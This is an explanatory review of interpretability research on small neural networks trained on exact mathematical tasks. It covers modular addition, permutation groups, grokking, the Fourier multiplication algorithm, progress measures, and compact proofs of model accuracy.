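# Interpretability of Neural Networks Trained on Algorithmic and Mathematical Tasks

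## Networks trained on problems with exact answers

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. One branch studies networks trained on algorithmic tasks, in which an exact mathematical rule determines every correct answer. Examples include adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, composing two permutations, and computing the output of a cipher. No such rule is known for text, images and other natural data. The networks are usually tiny, and researchers try to reverse-engineer them, which means using a network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure it carries out. Because researchers know the rule for the task, they can check whether a proposed procedure is mathematically sound and whether the network follows it.

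### The tasks

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, called the modulus. A twelve-hour clock adds modulo 12. Six hours after ten o'clock is four o'clock because 10 + 6 = 16, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 12. Subtraction and multiplication work the same way, and so does division if the modulus is prime. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 divided by 2 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 3.

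Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers modulo n under addition form the cyclic group $C_n$, with 0 as the identity and n − a as the inverse of a. The permutations of five objects form another group, $S_5$, which has 120 elements. Its operation is performing one permutation after another, and the order matters. For example, swapping the first two of the cards A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, but swapping the last two first gives C, A, B.

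The groups $C_{113}$ and $S_5$ are the standard cases for group composition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) treated addition modulo 113 as composition in $C_{113}$. They made $S_5$, the group of permutations of five elements, their main example, partly because every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some permutation group.

Any task that combines two elements a and b from a finite set can be written as a table with a row for each a, a column for each b and the answer in each cell. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on some of the cells and tested them on the rest, a problem they compared to a Sudoku. They gave each element an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show the numbers' digits or size, and any structure a network learned had to come from how the symbols combine. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication of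 the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for the network, up to a renaming of symbols.

Researchers are drawn to these problems because they can test a network on every possible input. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs and $S_5$ has 14,400, so they can measure accuracy exactly instead of estimating it. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) lists further advantages. Researchers can inspect every weight and complete hundreds of training runs in minutes. Repeated runs matter because a change in floating-point arithmetic alone flipped the outcome of 16–19% of individual runs. Researchers can also calculate the best score that any method could reach from a given set of training cells. When Ootani withheld one entire row of an addition table modulo 10, that maximum fell from 100% to 71% of the test cells.

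Ootani partly tested whether such measurements apply to bigger networks by training networks of 12 thousand, 1 million and 50 million parameters on the same small tables. None of 144 runs beat its calculated ceiling by a statistically significant margin. This supports applying quantities computed from the task to larger networks, but it does not show that those networks work the same way inside, and the experiments covered only small tasks.

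### Inside a small network

The best-known network in this literature is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113 (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). It is a small version of the type of network behind modern language models. Its input is a sequence of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign.

Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the entry for that number and 0 in the rest. The embedding matrix turns this list into 128 learned numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the embedding is a lookup table with one entry per symbol. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks the symbol's position in the sequence.

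The next step, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. Each of the network's four attention heads computes one weight per position, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. In this network, attention brings information about a and b together at the equals sign.

The result, x, passes to a hidden layer of 512 neurons (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. This bend is what makes the layer powerful, since without it every step after attention would collapse into one matrix multiplication. It is also what makes the layer hard to describe. Two further matrices turn the neurons' values into 113 logits, one score for each possible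 answer, and the highest score is the prediction:

$$\text{logits}(a,b) \approx W_U W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The approximation leaves out a path that bypasses the hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues found that removing it left accuracy unchanged.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The logits are converted into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, while one that gives the correct answer a probability near 1 has a loss near 0. Weight decay separately shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep restoring it. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 passes, with strong weight decay.

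### Functions as sums of waves

Much of what researchers have found in these networks only becomes visible after a change of notation, the discrete Fourier transform. Take any function f on the numbers 0 to n − 1, which is to say any list of n values. The transform rewrites it as a constant plus a sum of waves:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{k} \left[\, p_k \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k x}{n}\right) + q_k \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k x}{n}\right) \right]$$

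The wave of frequency k completes k full cycles as x runs from 0 to n. For n = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine. Together with the constant, they give 113 coefficients, which carry the same information as the 113 values.

Writing a function as a sum of waves changes how simple it looks. The list 3, 2, 1, 2 is the constant 2 plus a single cosine of frequency 1. The list 1, 0, 0, 0 requires a constant and a cosine at every available frequency, even though it looks simpler as a list. One-hot inputs are spread across frequencies in this way, so if a trained network's internal quantities use only a handful of frequencies, training has added structure that the inputs lacked. An internal quantity that varies as a single wave is called a Fourier feature, and the few frequencies a network relies on are called its key frequencies.

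For groups such as $S_5$, a single angle is not enough to represent an element, so matrices replace waves. A group's irreducible representations are the basic ways of writing its elements as matrices so that matrix multiplication matches the group operation. In $C_n$, the representations that correspond to frequencies are 2 × 2 rotation matrices, whose entries are the sines and cosines above.

### Grokking

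These tasks became popular in interpretability largely because of grokking, a late jump in accuracy on examples left out of training. Power and colleagues, who named the effect, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all of its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps, then climbed to near-perfect accuracy at close to a million.

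The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For $S_5$, with 25–30% of the table available, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tables, such as the one for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised their examples but did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the word "grokking" for cases with a large gap between fitting the training data and generalising, and warns against using it for every late improvement.

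The effect of weight decay on grokking varies between experiments. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, but they produced their famous division curve without it to show how late generalisation can come. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure that favours simpler solutions). Ootani re-examined an earlier finding that a moderate amount of weight decay works best, and found that the effect disappeared when the networks started from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

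Grokking is not limited to algorithmic tasks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used the way training and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (March 2026) still treated the cause of the delay in generalization as unresolved. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (October 2026) traces the delay in a simplified model to the combined effect of several factors, including the initial weights, the strength of the signal and the ratio of examples to dimensions. It also covers grokking without weight decay and cautions that similar learning curves can have different causes.

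For reverse-engineering, the cause of the delay matters less than what the network has learned by the end of it. A network that correctly fills in thousands of cells it never trained on must have learned more than a list of memorized answers, and the table is small enough that researchers can hope to find out what it learned.

### Testing an explanation

Researchers usually start by looking for structure in the weights. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of their networks and found the numbers of modular addition arranged around a circle. For $S_5$, the permutations formed clusters that were cosets, which are sets made by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to their embedding matrix and found that only 6 of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size, and the later layers used 5 of those. Patterns this clean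 are unlikely to be accidental, but they are suggestive evidence at best, because a network can contain a pattern that doesn't contribute to its answers.

A stronger test writes down a formula for some internal quantity and asks how much of the variation it reproduces. If y is the true value, ŷ the formula's value and ȳ the average, the variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

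Researchers can score a formula for a network's logits by the percentage of their variance it explains. A perfect formula scores 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%. The modular addition network has about 1.4 million logits across all inputs and answers, and Nanda and colleagues explained 95% of their variance with a sum of five cosine terms, one per key frequency. For a network trained on $S_5$, Chughtai and colleagues explained 84.8% with two terms, each derived from an irreducible representation. One representation records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other is made of 4 × 4 matrices.

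The 15% that the 84.8% figure leaves unexplained might be noise, or it might be where the network gets its hard cases right. Ablation, which removes or replaces part of the computation to see how the answers change, can help decide. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that their two terms predicted, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly worsening the predictions. When they removed the products of the 4 × 4 matrices from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from uniform guessing among 120 answers. Ablations on the modular addition network gave similar results. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, and deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it.

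Those experiments test whether a component is necessary, meaning the behaviour suffers without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the mechanisms researchers isolate are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. The results on small tasks with exact answers are unusually good by that standard.

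Because every possible input to these tasks can be listed, it is easy to mistake a complete description of what a network outputs for an explanation of how it computes it. A formula for the logits describes only the output, however well it fits. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge this about their own logit formula, which they could check "in a black-box manner", and then turn to the weights and neurons for evidence about the mechanism. The same problem can arise for a layer inside the network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier accounts of modular addition described what enters and leaves the ReLU layer, but confirmed the link between them only by running the layer on every possible input. That shows what the layer does for every input, but not why its weights produce that result.

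### Three views

On one view, this work shows that a trained network of this kind can be read as an algorithm, which a person can state in ordinary mathematics and confirm against the weights. The main evidence is Nanda and colleagues' finding that their network adds numbers by composing rotations of a circle.

On a more demanding view, an explanation should let one deduce a network's accuracy with less work than trying every input, and existing explanations fall short of full understanding because they don't allow this. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is based on this idea. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies a similar standard to *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks. Its researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters but not one with 432.

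Others accept these interpretations but doubt that similar analyses would work on large models. They argue that a person who already knows a short solution can easily recognise it in the weights, and that no such solution is available for most of what large models do. Nanda and colleagues conceded part of this, noting that their analysis took much manual effort and that their measures were specific to small networks on one task.

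These positions differ on several questions, including whether two different explanations of the same network can both pass the tests above and whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same procedure. Chughtai and colleagues found mixed evidence on the second question. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) separates how a network uses its Fourier features from why training produces them, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) tries to derive the features from first principles instead of finding them by inspection. It is also unclear how much of this work applies to tasks with less symmetry, such as multiplication or ciphers, to arithmetic inside language models, and to data that follows no exact rule.

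## The view that a trained network can be read as an algorithm

The best evidence that a trained network can be read as an algorithm is still the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. Nanda and Lieberum put an early version of the analysis online in August 2022 as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and the full paper followed in 2023.

The network received the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, and it learned a method that few people would think of using for addition. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles with trigonometric identities, and compares the result with every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication.

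### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle, each number x corresponds to a rotation of x steps, where a step is 1/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means performing one rotation after the other. Because 113 steps make a full turn, the combined rotation ends at the remainder of the sum after division by 113. The same works if each step is k/113 of a turn, for any whole number k from 1 to 112. The size of that step in radians is $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

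For each key frequency k, the embedding first converts a into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b. Since the embedding is a lookup table, it can hold a wave as easily as any other list of 113 values. Write $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$. The attention and hidden layers then combine the two points:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

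$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Next, the output weights compare this with every candidate answer c, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

The result is 1 if c is the right remainder and less than 1 otherwise. Finally, the network adds up these values over its key frequencies to get the logit for c:

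$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Only the step from a and b to a + b multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In the comparison with c, the sine and cosine of $w_k c$ are constants, so the network can store them as weights and take a weighted sum. Multiplying two varying quantities is harder for a network built mostly from weighted sums. Attention does part of this multiplication and the ReLU neurons do the rest. Other researchers later explained how.

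For a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, which leaves remainder 17 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, each step is about 44.6°, so 50 steps end at 70.1° and 80 steps end at 328.1°, ignoring whole turns. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for the first angle, and 0.849 and −0.528 for the second. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. Seventeen steps also end at 38.2°, so the answer 17 scores exactly 1 at this frequency.

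The network's key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, four of the 113 candidate answers score as follows:

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

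Being numerically close to the right answer does not raise an answer's score here. For example, 18 is off by one but scores far below 33, which is off by 16.

The table also shows why one frequency would be a poor choice. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle. Any other single frequency would have the same problem, because 113 is prime. Every frequency therefore visits the same 113 points on the circle in a different order, and some wrong answer always lands next to the correct one. But which wrong answers land there depends on the frequency. At k = 35, the answer 25 is almost exactly opposite the correct one and scores −0.990. The answer 33 still scores high at k = 35, but much lower at k = 52. With all five frequencies, 33 is the highest-scoring wrong answer and trails the correct one by 2.41.

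That margin matters because training rewards confident predictions. To bring the loss down to a few ten-millionths, the right answer has to beat every rival by roughly 15 logits. A single wave would need an amplitude of about 9,700 to do this, whereas five waves would need about 6.2 each. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the five waves incur a much smaller penalty. The trained network did not weight its frequencies equally, but the strongest was only about 1.6 times the weakest.

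### Checking the steps against the weights

A correct formula could still differ from what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues looked for each step inside the network.

The output end is the easiest to check. The product of the last two matrices is a 113 × 512 matrix that turns the activity of the hidden neurons into logits. A matrix of this size can detect up to 113 independent patterns of activity, but if the network uses the algorithm, it should need only ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from those ten alone, the difference from the original had a norm under 0.55% of the original's.

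They then measured the neurons' contribution along those ten directions. If the network implements the algorithm, this contribution should depend only on a + b. A function of a and b at one frequency can mix the products cos·cos, sin·sin, sin·cos and cos·sin in any proportion, but it depends only on a + b if the coefficients pair up as they do in the angle-addition identities. For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the measured function was 44.6 cos·cos − 43.6 sin·sin. For the sine direction, the coefficients of sin·cos and cos·sin were both 44.1. Across the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. This is stronger evidence than the periodic patterns in the embedding, because a network could easily have periodic parts without coefficients that match a trigonometric identity.

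Most individual neurons can also be described using a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a degree-two polynomial in the sine and cosine of a single frequency, which explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group, such as the 44 neurons at frequency 14, affects the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its own frequency. The network therefore runs five versions of the same calculation in parallel, one for each frequency.

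Each attention head splits its attention between a and b, and a wave at a single frequency explains 98–99% of the variance in that split. Two of the heads multiply this wave by values at the same frequency, which produces some of the products that the identities require. The other two have opposite attention patterns whose variations cancel, and they seem to do little more than amplify the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate.

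The remaining tests replace or delete parts of the network and measure the loss again:

| Change | Loss after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the softmax in attention with a straight line | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' activity outside the ten directions | 5.27 |
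| Delete all but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The loss rose when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five key frequencies from the logits, but not when they deleted any one of the other 51.

The simplified versions often do better than the real network. The clearest case is the formula in the last row, which explains 95% of the variance in the logits but has about a fifth of the original loss, so the remaining 5% must have been slightly hurting the predictions on balance. These improvements are tiny, though. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network already assigns the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, so the changes affect how confident the network is and not which answers it gets right. The row with a loss of 5.27 is more persuasive, because the network does worse than uniform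 guessing without the ten directions.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all the others instead lowered it, as before. Networks with two layers, other prime moduli and other amounts of training data gave broadly similar results. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some variation of the algorithm.

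The fit varied between networks. For a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits, even though the network's test loss was below one millionth. For networks trained with a small amount of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, it explained between 71% and 74%, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The variation also extends to the algorithm itself, since other researchers later found networks that add by a different method, known as the Pizza algorithm.

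### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in versions of the network saved earlier in training, and they defined two measures to do this.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the Fourier algorithm alone. To compute it, one writes the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, keeps only the constant and the terms that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the key frequencies, and calculates the loss.

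Excluded loss does the reverse, removing the key frequencies, keeping the rest, and measuring the loss on the training examples only. Memorisation should not depend on five particular frequencies, so removing them should hardly affect a network that has only memorised its examples. A network that relies on the algorithm should do badly without them, even on examples it has seen thousands of times.

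Nanda and colleagues used these two measures to divide training into three phases. They give the times in epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

Memorisation lasts until about epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the test loss and restricted loss remain high. The network is fitting the training examples without the frequencies it later uses.

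Circuit formation runs from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.) Training and test loss both stay flat during this phase, but the network is still changing. The excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies, even for examples it had already memorised. The restricted loss starts to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrinks.

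Cleanup takes place between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The test loss suddenly drops, and accuracy on unseen pairs approaches 100%. The restricted loss continues to fall, the excluded loss levels off, and the sum of the squared weights drops sharply. The embedding and output matrices become much more concentrated on a few frequencies.

The other four networks went through the same phases. All of them had finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times.

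The improvement before the jump is evidence against an earlier suggestion that grokking is a random search among solutions that fit the training examples, ending when one that generalises is found. A random search would not progress steadily towards that solution for thousands of epochs.

### Why accuracy rises so late

The network can have a working method of addition by epoch 9,400 and still fail on new pairs, because its logits are the sum of the Fourier terms and whatever remains of the memorised solution. On a training pair, the memorised part supports the right answer. On an unseen pair, it adds scores that have little to do with the right answer, and these can be larger than the margin the Fourier terms provide. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so it can stay low while the margin grows, then rise quickly once the margin exceeds the interference on most pairs. Consistent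 with this, when Nanda and colleagues computed accuracy from the key frequencies alone, it improved before the full network's accuracy did.

Nanda and colleagues suggest, in what they label as speculation, that weight decay explains why the network replaces a memorised solution that already fits the training data. Memorising requires more weight for every additional example, but the Fourier algorithm does not. With enough examples, the algorithm can reach the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The network still memorises first because memorising gives an immediate benefit. Each part of the algorithm is of little use until the others exist, so the pressure to improve any one part is weak at the start and grows as the rest develop. Once the algorithm is good enough, the weight penalty on the memorised solution exceeds the reduction in loss it provides, and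 weight decay removes it.

Several of Nanda and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, as one would expect if weight decay penalises memorising that many examples too heavily from the outset. Networks trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 401, which is more than twelve times as many examples as 30% modulo 113, also generalised immediately. Modulo 53, where there are few examples to memorise, networks generalised only when weight decay was five times higher. Without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

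Later experiments support this order of events but suggest that the boundaries between the phases are less sharp. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 transformers with the same architecture to add modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. All had fitted their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 1,970 steps before that point, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before it. Even 3,000 steps before that point, when the networks answered only 16% of the unseen pairs correctly, the restricted loss averaged 2.09, well below the 4.6 that uniform guessing would give.

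The general solution comes first, but in these runs often by only a small part of the training time, and the phases overlapped. Mehendale and Chopra take the rise in excluded loss as a sign that the memorised solution is disappearing, whereas Nanda and colleagues place most of the rise in circuit formation, before cleanup begins. Both readings are reasonable, because the excluded loss rises when a network can no longer answer without the key frequencies, and this can happen gradually while the algorithm is still improving. The phases are best treated as a convenient description of a continuous process.

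The same experiments tested whether the network generalises because it becomes simpler. Before the jump, each weight matrix needed between 27 and 53 independent directions to keep the network's outputs nearly unchanged, but only 11 to 17 by the time accuracy reached 95%. Forcing the matrices to be this narrow from the start did not bring the jump forward, although it should have if the narrowing caused the jump. Limiting the embedding in this way stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking within the training budget, and limiting the hidden layer's input weights left the average delay unchanged or made it longer. The narrowing therefore looks like a by-product of the change from one solution to the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives a similar account for two-layer networks, in which memorisation leads to two stages of generalisation as weight decay prunes the remaining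 noise and refines the Fourier features.

A more direct way to look for a hidden algorithm is to extract it from a network that performs badly. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97. The networks had one hidden layer and no attention, and Swaroop replaced up to 30% of the training labels with wrong answers. At 30%, the networks got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves that kept only the neuron's main frequency and phases (where the waves start). The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The procedure also recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had just finished memorising and had not yet grokked.

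This shows that a network that gets almost everything wrong can still contain the ingredients of the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the network was using them, because the rebuilding step requires knowing the form of the finished algorithm in advance and supplies clean waves that the network did not have. Swaroop also found that the input weights in these networks resemble square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than the transformer's smooth sine waves. Each neuron's output phase still equaled the sum of its two input phases, as addition requires. Two networks can therefore share the outline of an algorithm but implement it differently.

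### How far the claim goes

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". The evidence for the algorithm as a sequence of steps is very good. They located each step in particular weights, and the network performs about as well or better when only the proposed computation is left. But "fully" is too strong as a description of the entire network. Of the 512 neurons, 79 are not well explained by any single frequency, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency that later layers barely use. Yip and colleagues also pointed out that the analysis describes the ReLU layer's outputs without deriving them.

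Nanda and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept. They noted that it took manual effort and that their network solves its task with a single circuit, while larger models use many bigger circuits for much harder tasks. They were unsure whether the approach would scale to large models, or even whether all of a large model's sophisticated behaviour has an explanation that people could understand.

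As defined, the two progress measures can be used to detect hidden progress only in retrospect, because computing them requires the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. That still assumes that the task has a solution in terms of frequencies. The measures change before the jump, but they don't show when it will come, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for predicting this.

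How early the measures change also depends on the task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted them to networks that decide whether two numbers have the same parity. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, so it would have given almost no warning on this task, where one example network took roughly 9,600 epochs to reach 95% accuracy.

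## The view that existing explanations fall short of full understanding

Nanda and colleagues could describe each step of their network's addition, but they still had to run the network to find out how often it was right. Researchers who consider such explanations incomplete want to deduce the accuracy from the weights instead. Gross and colleagues want to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. ARC wants a best estimate of the accuracy, which it compares with the estimate from testing random inputs using the same amount of computing.

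### Proofs shorter than checking every input

Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. They prove that, for any network of the same design, this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy, so it is a guaranteed minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for judging explanations of neural networks, calls such a program a verifier. The proof is compact if the program takes few steps.

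Researchers use the explanation to choose what to calculate. For example, if they believe that a network ignores the order of its inputs, the program can measure the largest effect that order could have and allow for it, instead of going through every order. If the belief is wrong, this effect is large and the guaranteed accuracy drops, perhaps to zero. The guarantee is still true, because the proof covers every network of that design, including those that the explanation does not fit.

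Gross and colleagues compare their proofs to an ablation that gives the unexplained parts of a network whatever values would most harm its performance. This is a harsher test than most ablations, which set part of a network to zero or to its average value.

They tried the method on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no hidden layer of neurons. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

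The networks find the largest number by attending to it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average, so in the sequence 5, 20, 23, 9, the 23 should get about 41 times as much attention as the 20. The attention head then copies the number it attends to, because each number mainly raises its own logit. Position hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

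The longest proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Checking simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 23, 9 and 20, 20, 23, 9, which contain at most three different numbers, is enough to guarantee the right answer for 5, 20, 23, 9. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power. Even shorter proofs do not go through triples of numbers, but they rely on more of the explanation, for instance by treating attention as a function of a number's size alone.

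| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Quadratic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is a good tradeoff, since it lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points and needs about four million times less work. Beyond that, the guarantee falls quickly. On networks this small, the quadratic proof takes about as many operations as the sub-cubic one, so it has little advantage to offset its lower guarantee.

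Much of the loss comes from combining worst cases that never occur together. Suppose that when the last number is odd, one part of a calculation contributes 10 and another contributes −10, and when it is even, both contribute 0. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10. If we know what each part mainly depends on, we can group the parts so that they cancel. Gross and colleagues used this kind of trick in the sub-cubic proof, and without it the guarantee would have been only 34.9%.

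The main obstacle is unexplained noise. The matrix of attention scores is very nearly a single simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one, and replacing the matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of smaller matrices, and a proof that needs less computation would simplify each of those separately. The proof must then assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee trivial. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious problem for proofs about networks with many layers.

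They also found that, for proofs of the same length, a better explanation gives a better guarantee. When a proof relied on the single pattern, its guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. In the proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This supports using the guarantee to grade an explanation, although a clumsy proof can also produce a weak guarantee. Across 102 ways of writing the proof, the shorter ones generally left fewer free parameters unexplained. Other researchers have since used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that compose permutations.

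### What the ReLU neurons do in modular addition

The maximum networks are easier to analyse because they have no hidden layer, the part of the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues left unexplained. Yip and colleagues explained how such a layer works in transformers that add modulo 59, with the attention fixed to weight a and b equally. These networks use the Pizza algorithm, which is related to the one Nanda and colleagues found.

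When the network attends equally to a and b, it averages their points on each circle. For example, points at 20° and 80° average to a point at 50°, a little inside the circle. The angle for a + b is 100°, so the hidden layer has to double the averaged point's angle.

ReLU can do this because a wave with its negative half removed is no longer a single wave:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos t) = \tfrac{1}{\pi} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos t + \tfrac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2t - \tfrac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4t + \dots$$

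The $\cos 2t$ term has twice the original frequency, and the output weights pick it out. For a key frequency k, write $u$ for half the angle of a + b and $\gamma$ for the angle of a candidate answer c. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$. Apart from a scaling factor, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(u+\phi))$, and its output weight for c is proportional to $\cos(\gamma+2\phi)$. If the phases are spread around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel when the neurons are added up. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

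$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(u+\phi)]\,\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2u-\gamma)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\gamma$ equals $2u$, which is when c is the correct remainder. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width comes from the neuron's weights and whose height is the value of the integrand at the neuron's phase.

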